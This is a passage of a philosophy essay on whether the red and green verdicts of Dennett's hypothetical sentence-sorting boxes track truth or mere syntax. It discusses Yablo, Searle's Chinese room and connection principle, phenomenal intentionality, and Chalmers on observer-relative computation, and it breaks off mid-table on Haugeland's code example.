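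Hilary Putnam's example of a peg and a board supports Dennett's point about explanation. The board has a round hole one inch across and a square hole one inch wide. A rigid cubic peg 15/16 of an inch on each side goes through the square hole but not the round one, because each face of the peg is about 1.33 inches from corner to corner and neither the peg nor the board will bend. In principle one could work out the same result from the positions of all the particles, but the relevant facts would be lost among countless others. The explanation from size and rigidity also holds for pegs made of wood or steel.

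Putnam and Jerry Fodor used the fact that different materials can share a higher-level property to argue that physics can't explain everything the other sciences explain. *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism* (Sober 1999) criticises that argument, and a critic of the peg example could insist that a long and tedious explanation is still an explanation. But the example is useful even if the critic is right. The peg's particles do all the pushing, yet nobody concludes that the peg is only "as if" square. However, a sentence's truth, unlike a peg's shape, depends partly on things far away from it, so the example helps more with "this sentence is in box B's database" than with "this sentence is true".

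Stephen Yablo tries to answer both worries, about lower-level causes and about distant facts. In *Superproportionality and Mind-Body Relations*, he says that a cause should be in proportion to its effect, meaning that it should be enough for the effect without including a lot that wasn't needed. In his best-known example, a pigeon trained to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet chip. The scarlet was enough, but any red would have done. Yablo says that one candidate cause "screens off" another if the effect would still have happened with the first and without the second. Here red screens off scarlet, because the pigeon would have pecked at a red chip that wasn't scarlet. Yablo counts being red as part of being scarlet. His rule is that a cause must screen off anything it is part of, and that none of its own parts may screen it off.

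The exact bits of a red string are a bit like the scarlet. If someone had sent "No whale can fly" instead, the light would still have been red. The box is quite unlike the glass in this respect. If the soprano had sung the same words an octave lower, the glass would probably have survived, but the light stays red however much we change the form of a string, as long as it remains one of the truths in the database.

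The bits also screen off truth, however. If whales had started flying last night, the old string would still turn on the red light this morning. Yablo's answer is that this doesn't matter, because neither is part of the other. It would only matter on a far stricter rule, which he calls superproportionality, that *no* rival of any kind may screen off a cause. He thinks almost nothing could pass. Suppose it is a coin toss whether one candidate screens off another. Then each candidate has a 1/4 chance of surviving each rival, and the chance that all *n* candidates get eliminated is

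(1 − (1/4)^(n−1))^n

which comes to 56 per cent for two candidates and 98 per cent for five. Yablo admits that these statistics are crude, but the rule does look too strict.

That removes an objection to counting truth as a cause, but it doesn't yet show that truth is one. To show that, Yablo describes a contestant who wins a game show because his beliefs about snack food are mostly correct. He would still have won if the questions had been different, or if the facts had been different and his beliefs had matched them. So the correctness of his beliefs explains his win better than a list of them would. The same might be said of the boxes, because if whales did fly, and Al and Bo had both recorded it, the lights would still have matched the buttons.

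But the Lagos example causes trouble here. Two databases that both give the right answers to the same questions must agree, so agreement is part of their both being right. If they had agreed without being right, the lights would still have matched. So by Yablo's own rule, the match is caused by the databases' agreement rather than their truth. Truth still explains why two men working separately ended up agreeing.

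Tiehen (2011), in *Disproportional mental causation*, offers counterexamples to the claim that causes must be proportionate to their effects, and recommends that we stop treating mental states and their physical bases as competing causes. It seems odd to deny that agony made somebody wince just because a milder pain would have done the same. If Tiehen is right, truth could be a cause even when something else fits the effect more closely. But then we can't argue that truth is the cause because it fits better than the bits do.

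Dretske's own solution also puts the influence of meaning at an earlier stage. He distinguishes the cause that triggers a behaviour from the causes that set up the system to respond to that trigger in that way. A pupil raises her hand because of a brain state, which came to have this effect while she was learning because it indicated that raising a hand gets the teacher's attention. Bo set up the box, and he entered "Whales don't fly" because he had learned that they don't. Critics object that this makes meaning relevant only to the past, whereas we think our beliefs make a difference *now*. They also point out that even during learning, brain states respond only to what is nearby.

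Lalor thinks that Dretske and Dennett concede too much when they leave the explanation of individual actions to neurons. He imagines a man who wants briquettes for his grill. The man can't recognise briquettes, but he can look up a dealer who does. He could have got them in many other ways, with different bodily movements, so we have to mention briquettes to explain what he is doing. This is plausible for someone who can keep looking until he finds what he wants, but Box B doesn't look for anything. So meaning may explain something about Bo that it doesn't explain about the box, but that depends on what Bo can do, and the same explanation would apply to a robot that went out and found briquettes. Lalor's argument doesn't support the idea that a syntactic explanation is enough to show that something is a mere imitation.

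### Phonemes and colours

Examples help explain Dennett's comparison with the English "r" and with colours. The sound of an "r" varies with the speaker's accent and age, and with the neighbouring sounds. A ripe tomato, a ruby and a red traffic light send different mixtures of wavelengths to the eye. They all look red partly because the eye has only three kinds of colour receptor, so many different mixtures can affect it in the same way.

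These parallels are good evidence that a property can be real without having a simple physical description. We don't say that tomatoes are only "as if" red. But colour is easier to describe than Dennett suggests, if the description can refer to the eye. Since 1931, engineers have had an international standard for calculating which mixtures of wavelengths will look the same colour to a typical observer. This calculation is like using box B's program to say which strings are red, except that it is short.

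A more serious difference between redness and truth is that, on one common view, to be red is to look red to normal people in normal light. If so, normal people can't all be wrong about the colour of ripe tomatoes, though they could all be wrong about the capital of Nigeria. So on that view redness is more like being *counted* as true by box B than like being true.

Someone could agree with Dennett that the red light responds to truth and still doubt that anything inside the box means that whales don't fly. A farm machine that sorts tomatoes responds to redness, and the tomatoes really are red, but few people would say that the machine sees red. Similarly, "Whales don't fly" is a true sentence of English because of how English speakers use those words, whatever box B does with it.

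## Searle's as-if intentionality and the appeal to consciousness

Some of the philosophers in Dennett's fable say that the red strings have only "as if" semantic properties. The phrase has a definite meaning in the work of John Searle. In *The Rediscovery of the Mind* (1992), Searle explains it by comparing three sentences about thirst, which run roughly as follows:

- "I am thirsty, because I haven't had a drink all day."
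- "My lawn is thirsty, because nobody has watered it for a week."
- "In French, 'j'ai grand soif' means 'I am very thirsty'."

The sentence about the speaker is true because the speaker consciously feels thirst, which involves a desire to drink. Searle calls this intrinsic intentionality. The sentence about the lawn is a harmless metaphor. A dry lawn is in a condition that would make a person thirsty, so we talk as if the lawn were thirsty. The French sentence really does mean something, but the same sounds could have meant something else, or nothing. Their meaning comes from how French speakers use them, so their intentionality is derived.

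Searle insists that as-if intentionality is not a kind of intentionality. If a lawn is only "as if" thirsty, it has no thirst. He does count derived intentionality as real, since a map of California literally represents California. By "intrinsic" intentionality he means only intentionality that is neither as-if nor derived. One of his examples is a strong desire for a cold beer.

### Which label fits the boxes?

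On these definitions, strings such as "Whales don't fly" have derived meaning, like any sentence in a book, so the philosophers in the fable chose the wrong label for them. The entries in box B's database also have derived meaning, because Bo designed his notation to record facts about whales and capitals.

"As if" could apply only to what the box does with these symbols. If someone says that box B *believes* that whales don't fly, or *judges* the sentence true, Searle would treat the claim like the remark that a thermostat perceives changes in temperature.

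Even calling a sentence's meaning "derived" is open to dispute when no person chose the sentence. *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025) argues that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if a speaker's intentions give them one. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, lack such intentions, so on this argument their outputs mean nothing. Box A also picks its own sentences, but Al and Bo meant it to send English truths when someone presses *a*. Similarly, a railway company means its automatic announcements to be about trains, although no employee decides to say that the 10.15 is late. In cases like these, the designers' intentions seem to be enough to give the sentences meaning. Nobody sets up a comparable scheme for a chatbot's sentences, so the argument may be stronger for chatbots.

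### The gut brain and the falling stone

Some philosophers deny that intrinsic and as-if intentionality differ in principle. Searle answers them with a passage from the journal *Pharmacology*, in which Sarna and Otterson describe how food moves through the body. They call the gut "a highly intelligent organ" that senses the quantity, chemistry and thickness of the food and adjusts its contractions to suit. They add that people often call the gut wall the "gut brain" because of its "decision making ability". Searle asks whether anyone really thinks that there is no difference in principle between the gut brain and "the brain brain".

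He also offers a reductio ad absurdum, an argument that a view must be false because it leads to something absurd. Everything follows laws of nature, so everything behaves with some regularity, and we can describe any regular behaviour as if it had a purpose. A dropped stone falls a distance of ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. One could say that the stone follows this rule because it wants to reach the centre of the earth. If as-if intentionality were no different from real intentionality, the stone would have desires, water would be ingenious for finding the easiest way downhill, and everything else in the universe would be mental too.

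Jafarov (2019), in *Intentionality and Perception*, sets out Dennett's reply to this sort of objection. Dennett imagines someone who says that the lectern in his lecture room believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. The lectern does stay there, but the physical facts already led us to expect that, so the belief and the desire add nothing. A description in terms of beliefs has to improve on the predictions we could make without it. Jafarov concludes that Searle's reductio does not work against Dennett's view.

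The stone fails this test as clearly as the lectern. If it falls from a height of 20 metres, the formula predicts that it will land in about two seconds. Someone who attributes a wish to the stone can't work out that time without the formula. Attributing the wish also suggests some wrong predictions, such as that a stone that lands on a ledge will look for a way round. The boxes pass the test, because someone who reads a new string as a sentence and treats box B as well informed can predict the light without working through the program.

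So Dennett can reject Searle's line without giving desires to stones. But this doesn't show that the box has real beliefs. Most of the improvement comes from treating the strings as true or false, which Searle allows because their meaning is derived. Searle can also agree that "box B believes it" is a useful thing to say, just as "the lawn is thirsty" is useful to a gardener deciding what to water. For him, a description's usefulness depends on the people who use it, but whether someone has a belief doesn't. A being that could calculate the path of every particle in Bo's body might not need to mention beliefs to predict what he will do, and it would be strange to conclude that Bo has none.

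The gut is a harder case than the stone. "It senses thick food and adjusts" usefully summarizes a lot of chemistry, so the gut may pass Dennett's test to a small degree. Dennett can accept that, because he thinks real intentionality builds up gradually from simpler cases. Searle admits there are marginal cases, such as fleas and grasshoppers, but denies that they remove the distinction.

### The Chinese room

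Searle's reason for grouping computers with the lawn comes from an earlier thought experiment. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) imagines himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. He knows no Chinese and can tell the characters apart only by shape. People outside send in more characters, and the rules tell him which ones to send back. He doesn't know that the characters he receives are stories and questions, or that the ones he sends back are answers. In time his answers become as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word. He argues that a computer running the same program has nothing he lacks, so it doesn't understand either.

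He could do the same in box B. Suppose he sits inside with Bo's program on paper and receives a string of 10,000 ones and zeros. Working through the program's three billion steps at one a second would take him about 95 years. He would then write down a 1, and the red light would come on. Although he speaks English, he would have no idea that the string was an English sentence about whales.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* gives the premises as Searle stated them in 1990. In slightly simpler words, they are:

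1. Programs are formal, or syntactic.
2. Minds have mental contents, or semantics.
3. Syntax by itself neither amounts to semantics nor suffices for it.
4. So programs neither amount to minds nor suffice for them.

The Chinese room story supports the premise that syntax doesn't suffice for semantics. (Searle later argued that even syntax exists only relative to an observer.) Some early critics objected that the characters have meaning whether or not the man in the room knows it. Searle answered that this meaning is only derived, because it depends on the Chinese speakers outside.

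The conclusion is only that running a program isn't enough for understanding, so something that runs a program might still understand for another reason. Searle accepts this. He supposes that people run any number of programs, in the sense that a program would correctly describe what they do, and people can think. To show that box B doesn't understand its sentences, he needs to show that it also lacks whatever else understanding requires.

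### The systems reply and the robot reply

Many critics agree that the man in the room doesn't understand Chinese, but say that the whole system of man, rules, notes and stores of characters does. Searle replies that the man could memorise all of it and work outdoors. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know that the stories were about hamburgers. Searle adds that if an input, an output and a program between them were enough for understanding, the stomach would understand things too, because one can describe digestion as information processing.

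Memorising the rules may not help Searle's case. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reports Jack Copeland's point that parts of our brains solve the equations needed to catch a cricket ball, though we may be unable to solve them ourselves. So something inside Searle might understand Chinese even if he doesn't. David Cole asks what would happen if the people outside asked "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The answers wouldn't be Searle's, because they wouldn't draw on his memories or opinions. If anyone understood them, it would be a different person created by the running program, so asking Searle whether he understands wouldn't settle whether anyone does.

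These replies show that the man's ignorance is weak evidence about whether the system understands, but not that it does understand. Searle complains that his critics simply insist that it must. Cole's argument is also weaker for box B, which never has a conversation and only turns on lights. Nothing about the lights suggests a person who has a height or ate breakfast.

Other critics concede that a computer in a closed room can't understand, but think that a robot with a camera and limbs could. Searle imagines himself inside the robot, following the same rules as before. He doesn't know that some of the symbols he receives come from the camera, or that some he sends out move the legs. He also rightly points out that these critics have stopped claiming that a program alone is enough. But his ignorance is no better evidence here than it was in the room. He doesn't know what the camera is pointing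 at, just as no single nerve cell in Bo's head knows what Bo is looking at.

A further objection makes the machine more like Bo. It supposes that a program simulates every nerve cell in a Chinese speaker's brain as she answers questions, and argues that if the machine doesn't understand Chinese, then neither does she. Searle replies by imagining a man who operates a network of water pipes, with a connection for each junction between nerve cells. The system produces the right answers, but Searle finds it absurd to say that the man and the pipes together understand Chinese. He says the pipes reproduce the pattern of the brain's activity but not its power to cause understanding.

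### The right biology

Searle thinks Bo has this causal power and box B lacks it. He holds that brains cause consciousness through biological processes, and that consciousness is as natural as digestion or photosynthesis. In 1980 he wrote mainly about understanding, but by 1992 he was calling consciousness the central mental notion, the one we need in order to understand all the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that his original argument doesn't directly support this change, since someone could think that a program creates understanding without creating consciousness.

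Searle accepts that consciousness may not require a brain like ours. Creatures on other planets might use a different chemistry, and silicon chips would work if they had the same power as nerve cells to cause consciousness. Similarly, aeroplanes can fly without feathers, but they must overcome gravity, as birds do. He suspects that only a limited range of materials will work, as with digestion.

Searle's critics asked how he knows that other people understand anything. If he goes by their behaviour, he should say the same of a computer that behaves the same way. Searle replies that we don't go by behaviour alone. He is sure that his dog is conscious both because it behaves appropriately and because he can see that its eyes, ears and skin work much as his do. He is relying on the principle that similar causes have similar effects, which scientists also use when they compare a cat's colour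 vision with ours. If they found a feature of the nervous system that was always present in conscious people and whose removal always made them unconscious, they could look for it in snakes and mites.

This gives Searle a serious answer to the equal-treatment argument. Each of us knows one case of understanding at first hand, our own, and Bo's brain is very like ours, while Box B resembles us only in the answers it gives. Searle's answer doesn't require Bo's nerve cells to respond to meaning in ways that physics can't explain.

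But it is an answer about evidence. The similarity gives us good reason to think that Bo understands, but its absence isn't an equally good reason to think that the box doesn't, unless we already know that nothing else could cause understanding. Searle acknowledges that his principle gives sufficient conditions for ascribing mental states but not necessary ones. He is confident that his table and his computer are unconscious, but admits that he can't prove it.

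In 1980 Searle gave a more direct reason for refusing to credit machines with thoughts. He granted that we would naturally ascribe thoughts to a robot that behaved just like a person, but said we would stop once we could explain its behaviour without them, especially if we knew that it ran a formal program. A complete neuroscience, however, would also let us explain Bo's behaviour without mentioning thoughts. Searle could reply that neuroscience would be explaining how Bo's thoughts come about. But then he would be denying the robot thoughts because it lacks a brain, not because we can explain its behaviour in other terms.

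One of Searle's thought experiments shows how hard it could be to find out who is conscious. Doctors gradually replace a failing brain with silicon chips, and the patient's behaviour stays normal. Searle thinks it possible that the patient's consciousness would shrink to nothing while the patient's voice went on reporting red objects. In his *Review of Searle, The Rediscovery of the Mind*, Dennett (1993) objects that a new consciousness might instead take over the body as the old one fades. The dying patient couldn't tell whether this was happening, and Dennett argues that neurophysiologists couldn't either. If consciousness is what separates Bo from the box, we need a way to find out what has it, and Searle doesn't provide one for a case like this.

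### The connection principle

At any moment, people are not thinking about most of the things they believe. Searle has a belief that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris even when it is far from his mind. The fatty coating on his nerve fibres is not conscious either, and his thinking depends on it, but it isn't a belief about anything. To explain the difference, he proposes the connection principle, which says that every unconscious intentional state is in principle accessible to consciousness. His argument is roughly this:

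1. Every intentional state represents its object in a particular way, which Searle calls its aspectual shape. A man can want water without wanting H₂O, although they are the same stuff.
2. Behaviour doesn't determine the aspectual shape, because anyone who looks for water is also looking for H₂O. Facts about nerve cells, described only as facts about nerve cells, don't determine it either.
3. When a man is in a dreamless sleep, nothing is going on in his brain except the activity of nerve cells. He still believes that Denver is the capital of Colorado.
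4. So his belief has an aspectual shape only because those nerve cells can cause a conscious thought that has it.

Searle compares this with calling a substance a poison. The word describes what the substance can do, even when it isn't harming anyone.

But box B seems to have something like aspectual shape without consciousness. Suppose Bo entered "The Morning Star is a planet" and never recorded that the Morning Star is also the Evening Star. The box might then flash red for "The Morning Star is a planet" and green for "The Evening Star is a planet", although both sentences are about Venus.

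Searle would reply that this is a difference only for the people who interpret the box. He considers a philosophical zombie, a being that behaves like a person but has no consciousness. It might say that it wants water and doesn't want H₂O, but Searle asks what would make it true that it means by those words what we mean. He draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine, who argued that no facts about what people say and do settle whether a word means "rabbit" or "stage in the life history of a rabbit". Searle thinks this is right about zombies but not about conscious people, who know which they mean.

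Critics have objected to several of these steps. Dennett takes an aspectual shape to be just the description under which someone thinks of a thing, and sees no good reason why such descriptions can't be unconscious. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Phenomenal Intentionality* (2016, revised May 2026) reports further objections. Robert Van Gulick argues that Searle smuggles consciousness into the notion of aspectual shape from the start. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore attack the phrase "in principle". Searle allows that brain damage or repression may stop a belief from ever becoming conscious, so the phrase can't mean that the person will be able to bring the belief to mind. Fodor and Lepore argue that no reading of the phrase makes the principle both plausible and strong enough to rule out the unconscious representations that cognitive scientists talk about.

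Dennett's example of a spider shows what the principle would mean for scientists. Suppose they find that one state of the spider's nervous system represents where a fly is in the web and another represents the best route to it. On Searle's view, their description is literally true if spiders are conscious and metaphorical otherwise. But Searle says he has no idea whether fleas, grasshoppers, crabs or snails are conscious. The scientists could therefore explain exactly how the spider catches flies without knowing whether they had found any representations. Searle can fairly say that there is a fact about the spider whether or not anyone knows it, but a principle that nobody can apply to a spider is little help in deciding whether a machine has representations.

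### Consciousness as the source of meaning

The connection principle is an early version of what philosophers now call the phenomenal intentionality theory. Its supporters think that intentionality comes from phenomenal consciousness, the felt side of experience. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three versions. Angela Mendelovici and David Pitt defend the strong version, that experience constitutes every intentional state. Most supporters hold the moderate version, which also allows for intentional states that get their intentionality at least partly from conscious ones. The weak version is only that experience constitutes *some* intentional states, which many philosophers outside the movement accept.

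Searle says little about why meaning should depend on consciousness, and Terence Horgan and John Tienson try to explain it. They point out that when someone sees a red pen on a table, the red looks like a property of an object at a certain place in the room, so the experience already presents the world as being a certain way. They argue that thoughts have a feel too, and that there is something it is like to wonder whether to cook meatloaf for dinner. If Horgan and Tienson are right, two beings who had exactly the same experiences all their lives would share many of their beliefs, even if one of them were a brain in a vat that received all its signals from a computer.

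The case for phenomenal intentionality is good for perception, because it is hard to imagine experiencing red without representing anything as red. It is harder to say what experience contributes to understanding "New York is the capital of Spain". Supporters often argue that only consciousness can settle whether someone is thinking of rabbits or of undetached rabbit parts, but this requires the two thoughts to feel different, which is controversial. Some supporters, such as Brian Loar and Adam Pautz, in effect limit phenomenal intentionality to perception and other sensory states.

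The arrival of language models has renewed this debate. *No Consciousness?* (Masi, 2026) argues that there is no meaning without consciousness. *Understanding without Consciousness* (Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi, 2026) replies that the structure of meaning is distinct from conscious access to it, so understanding needn't involve experience. *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models* (Krzanowski, 2025) argues that consciousness wouldn't be enough to give a language model meanings of its own, using a thought experiment in which a person copies hieroglyphs with full awareness but has no idea what they mean.

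The Chinese room supports Krzanowski's point. The man in it is conscious of the shapes and the rules throughout, yet he understands no Chinese, so he can't be lacking consciousness in general. He would have to lack the particular experience of understanding Chinese. If that only means whatever experience comes with understanding, we must already know who understands before we can say who has that experience.

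Some versions of the theory avoid this circle. White (2026) defends one in which experience is more basic than intentionality and gives rise to it, so it should be possible to describe the experience without mentioning meaning. Pitt (2024) instead identifies intentional states with conscious ones, which doesn't by itself guarantee that such a description is possible. Bourget (2025), who also supports the theory, allows that we might have some phenomenal intentionality without being aware of it. That would make it even harder to tell from reports who or what has it.

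It is also unclear whether the theory excludes box B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the strong and moderate versions as claims about all *actual* intentional states, which leaves room for possible ones that have nothing to do with consciousness. Uriah Kriegel goes further and holds that some unconscious states have the content that an ideally rational interpreter would ascribe to them. The relevant conscious states then belong to this possible interpreter. If unconscious processes in Bo's brain can have content in this way, the states of box B presumably could too. The box's states could then have meaning without the box being conscious, though all meaning would still depend on consciousness.

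### A dormant belief and an inattentive judge

Suppose Bo is in a dreamless sleep. Nearly everyone would say he still believes that whales don't fly. But he is no more conscious than box B, so what makes the record in his brain a belief if the record in the box's database isn't one?

Searle would answer that Bo's brain state can make Bo think consciously about whales. Box B's record can also lead to conscious thoughts, when the red light makes a scientist think about whales, but those thoughts are the scientist's. This is a real difference between Bo and the box. Horgan and Tienson would point instead to how Bo's dormant belief connects with his conscious states. Mendelovici and Pitt deny that dormant beliefs can borrow intentionality in this way. On their view, it seems to follow that if Bo is having no experience, nothing in him is about whales until he wakes up and thinks of them. That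 treats Bo and the box alike for the night, but it also implies that people lose nearly all their beliefs when they fall asleep.

Searle avoids that consequence, but he has to accept that a state can be about whales while it consists only of unconscious matter with the right connections. An opponent can then ask why the connections have to lead to a conscious thought, rather than just to the right answer when someone asks a question. Searle's only reply is the argument from aspectual shape, so his account of dormant beliefs is no stronger than that argument.

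Now suppose Bo is awake, near the end of a long shift of sorting sentences, and thinking about dinner. "Whales don't fly" comes up and he presses the button for the red light. A minute later he couldn't say what the sentence was. Searle compares consciousness to an on/off switch that works like a dimmer once it is on. A bored, inattentive person is still conscious, but less so. So Searle could say that Bo understood the sentence dimly.

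Perhaps he did, but it isn't obvious that this dim experience made him press the right button. People take in the meanings of words without trying. If someone has to name the ink colour of the word "green" printed in red, the word slows them down even though they are trying to ignore it. That doesn't prove that anyone understands a word with no experience of its meaning, but suppose Bo did so this time. By the connection principle, his judgement would still be genuine, because he could have thought about the sentence consciously if someone had stopped him in time. The difference between his verdict and the box's would then lie in something he could have done but didn't.

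A defender of Searle can reply that unused abilities still matter, since a sleeping pilot knows how to fly. That is true, but the pilot's ability to fly a plane is the same ability we credit him with when we say he knows how to fly. Bo has many abilities that box B lacks, such as explaining why whales don't fly and changing his mind about it. Searle still has to show why the ability to have a conscious thought is the one that gives Bo's verdict its meaning.

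## Whether syntax is a plainer fact than meaning

The philosophers in Dennett's fable who call the strings' semantic properties "as if" also say that red and green are *really* complicated syntactic properties. They assume that the boxes contain symbols as a plain physical fact, and that people add the meanings afterwards. Searle assumed this too when he described the Chinese room, but ten years later he decided it was a mistake.

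### Searle's argument that observers supply the syntax

Searle's *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a 1990 address to the American Philosophical Association, starts from Turing's account of computation. A Turing machine has a tape marked with 0s and 1s, and it rewrites marks and moves the tape according to its instructions. But a laptop has no 0s, 1s or tape inside it. Engineers have chosen physical states, such as two voltages, that can count as 0s and 1s, and other states would have worked as well. Searle cites writers who describe computers made of water pipes, trained pigeons, or cats, mice and cheese.

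Engineers can make carburettors from different materials too, such as brass or steel. But a carburettor has to produce a certain physical effect, which is why nobody proposes to make one out of pigeons. A computer only needs states that someone can label 0 and 1 and that follow one another in the right order. Searle draws this argument from the difference:

1. Computation is by definition the manipulation of symbols.
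2. Physics doesn't define "symbol" or "same symbol", although every symbol is some physical thing.
3. So people assign computation to physical systems and don't discover it there.
4. So nobody could discover that a brain, or anything else, is a digital computer in its own right.

Box B illustrates the second step. The same 1 might be a pulse in the copper wire, then a voltage in a chip, then a magnetised patch on a disk. These have little in common physically. They are all 1s because Bo's design treats them alike.

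Searle compares computers with chairs. An explorer might find a rock shaped like a chair, but it wouldn't function as a chair unless someone used it or regarded it as one. In the same way, scientists might find a pattern of events in the brain that matches the steps of a program, but calling that pattern a computation adds an interpretation. Searle concludes that "The brain is a digital computer" is not even false, because it has no clear sense.

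He also says that, on the usual definition of computation, the wall behind him is running WordStar, an early word processor, because some pattern in the movements of its molecules has the same structure as the program. If the wall is big enough, then on that definition it is running every program.

### What becomes of "merely syntactic"

If Searle is right, the voltages and magnetised patches in box B count as symbols only when someone interprets them that way, and saying what the symbols mean takes a further interpretation. Someone who calls the box "merely syntactic" is therefore already interpreting it. So a philosopher who dismisses the box's semantic properties because they depend on interpreters has to dismiss its syntactic properties for the same reason.

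Syntax may depend on meaning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems*, a common objection to defining computation by syntax alone is that it seems hard to say what the basic symbols are without relying on what they mean. The objection isn't decisive, since peg solitaire has definite pieces that don't mean anything. But it makes it harder to treat syntax as the more basic fact and meaning as something merely added to it.

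According to premise (3) of the equal-treatment argument, every response of Bo's brain has a complete syntactic explanation. Searle would reject this, because he thinks a brain has no syntax of its own. The premise should instead be that every response has a complete *physical* explanation, one that doesn't mention meaning. The premise about box B needs the same change. The argument then works as well as before, and the objection that brains work by chemistry no longer applies.

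Searle can still treat Bo and the box differently, because he thinks that Bo is conscious and the box isn't. But then his case against the box rests entirely on consciousness, and the word "syntactic" adds nothing to it.

### Why the wall isn't running WordStar

Searle asserts that the wall is running WordStar but doesn't prove it. In 1988, Hilary Putnam had published a detailed proof of a similar claim for simple programs that take no input. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, answers both.

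A switch with two states, A and B, is enough to show how the trick works. The switch changes state when someone taps it and otherwise stays as it is. Now suppose someone taps a wall whenever they tap the switch. The wall never returns to exactly the same physical state, because its molecules keep moving and its temperature drifts, so we can give its states at four successive times different labels, w1 to w4.

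| Time | State of the switch | State of the wall | Label for the wall's state | Tap? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12:00 | A | w1 | A | yes |
| 12:01 | B | w2 | B | no |
| 12:02 | B | w3 | B | yes |
| 12:03 | A | w4 | A | |

With these labels, the wall has gone through the same sequence as the switch. The method would work for a longer run or a bigger program, as long as someone writes the labels after seeing what happened.

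Chalmers objects that a program also specifies what *would* happen in other circumstances. If nobody had tapped at 12:00, the switch would still have been in A at 12:01. The wall would have been in w2, which is labeled B, if taps make no difference to it, or in some other state with no label if they do. Either way, the wall doesn't do what the switch does, and the match in the table is an accident of that run.

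This requirement is easier to meet than it looks. If the plaster is soft and every tap leaves a dent, someone could label the wall A whenever it has an even number of dents and B whenever it has an odd number. The wall would then behave like the switch however often anyone tapped it. Chalmers admits that the requirement has a general loophole. Suppose one device answers "zero" whatever number it receives, and a second checks whether the number is prime and then answers "zero" anyway. If the first device also keeps a record of its inputs and has a dial that stays where someone sets it, it meets the requirement for running the second device's program.

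Chalmers closes most of the loophole by describing a program's state as a combination of many smaller states. Each smaller state must correspond to a separate region of the machine, and each region must respond correctly to every combination of states in the others. A fake could pass this test only if every region kept a record of all the others. With just three regions, the records would triple in length at every step, reaching about 5 × 10^47 times their original length after a hundred steps. WordStar needs thousands of memory cells, so no actual wall is running it.

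Chalmers concedes that such a fake is still logically possible, and that his definition needs a further condition to exclude it. Anderson and Piccinini have since proposed one, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. They require that a physical state carry no more information about the course of the computation than its label does. The wall fails this test as well, because anyone who knows that it is in w4 can infer that it has already been through B twice, which they couldn't infer from the label A.

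Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, rejects this line of reply and argues that over a limited time every ordinary physical system goes through the steps of any program's run. Bishop may have a point about whether running a program produces experience. It would be odd if what someone feels now depended on how their brain would have reacted to things that never happened. But the dispute about box B does depend on counterfactuals, because it is about what the light responds to, and a light responds to a string only if some other string would have had a different effect.

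### How much is still up to the observer

Searle expected a reply like Chalmers's. He granted that a tighter definition of computation could probably exclude the wall, but said that people would still be assigning the symbols. An example in Shagrir's *Computation, implementation, cognition* supports Searle on this point. An electronic gate has two inputs and handles three levels of voltage: low (under 2.5 volts), middle (2.5 to 5) and high (5 to 10). Its output is high if both inputs are high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. If only high voltages count as 1, the gate outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, so it computes "and". If middle voltages also count as 1, it outputs 1 when at least one input is 1, so it computes "or". Both labellings pass Chalmers's counterfactual test.

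So physics doesn't determine whether this gate is an "and" gate or an "or" gate, but it does determine that the gate is an "and" gate on one labelling, an "or" gate on the other, and running WordStar on neither. Chalmers accepts that observers can choose which of a system's programs to talk about, but he insists that whether the system is running a given program is objective. *Computation in Context* (2024) defends a similar position, on which a system computes only relative to some way of regarding it, but not just any program will fit once that way is fixed. Speed is also relative without being merely "as if", since a passenger on a train is at rest relative to the seat but really is moving relative to the track.

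The comparison also helps with the complaint that, if Searle is right, no machine computes anything. Suppose an object is in a computational state whenever someone *could* label it that way. Then the output of Shagrir's gate is both a 0 and a 1 when it is in the middle. The states of a program are supposed to exclude one another, so nothing could run a program. We can avoid the contradiction by saying that the output is a 0 on one labelling and a 1 on the other. Searle's own answer, for the computers that people buy, is that their users supply the interpretation. But he also says that a computer is just an electronic circuit without someone to interpret it, and it would be strange if a machine left on overnight stopped computing once all its users were asleep.

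Preston, in *From Observer-Relativity to Assignment-Dependence*, offers a more sensible version of the view. He thinks computers literally compute, but only because someone once decided which of their states would be 0s and which 1s. Similarly, a piece of paper is money because a central bank gave it that status, and it stays money whatever its holder thinks. On this account, a historical fact about Bo makes box B a computer. But Bo's choices also gave the entries in its database their meanings, so the syntax has the same kind of source as the meaning.

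Others deny that syntax exists only when someone assigns it. Endicott (1996), in *Searle, Syntax, and Observer Relativity*, argues that Searle's key premises need more support and says that Searle uses "intrinsic" in at least three ways. Sometimes it means that lower-level facts determine a property, sometimes that physics can define it, and often just that it is real. But a property can be real without appearing in physics. Preston points out that a heart pumps blood whether or not anyone treats it as a pump, even though physicists don't study the property of being a pump. If being a symbol is like being a pump, the way box B's parts work together may be enough to give it symbols.

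That would make syntax an objective fact, but not the only one. Searle says that defenders of the computer model of the mind treat the lowest level of 0s and 1s as real and everything above it as "as-if". Endicott replies that this gets them wrong, and cites Haugeland, who calls it foolish to say that computers only shuffle ones and zeros. One physical object can be several machines at once, depending on the level of description. A chess computer shuffles bits at one level and chooses moves at another, and for Haugeland neither is what it *really* does. By the same reasoning, shuffling bits is no more what box B really does than looking up sentences in a database is.

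### A code with a right reading

If the counterfactual test shows that some ways of labelling a machine's states are better than others, meanings may pass a similar test. Haugeland imagines finding a machine that prints strings of ordinary digits and arithmetical signs in what looks like random order. Taken at face value they are gibberish. But the marks might be in code, with "5" standing for plus, say, and the equals sign for the number one. There are fifteen different marks, and if each stands for one of the usual fifteen meanings, the number of possible keys is

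15 × 14 × 13 × … × 1 = 1,307,674,368,000

Haugeland tries two of them on six of the machine's outputs:

| Output | First key | Second key |
|---|---|---|
| = 5 = 1 ÷ | 9 ÷ 9 = 8 | 1 + 1 = 2 |
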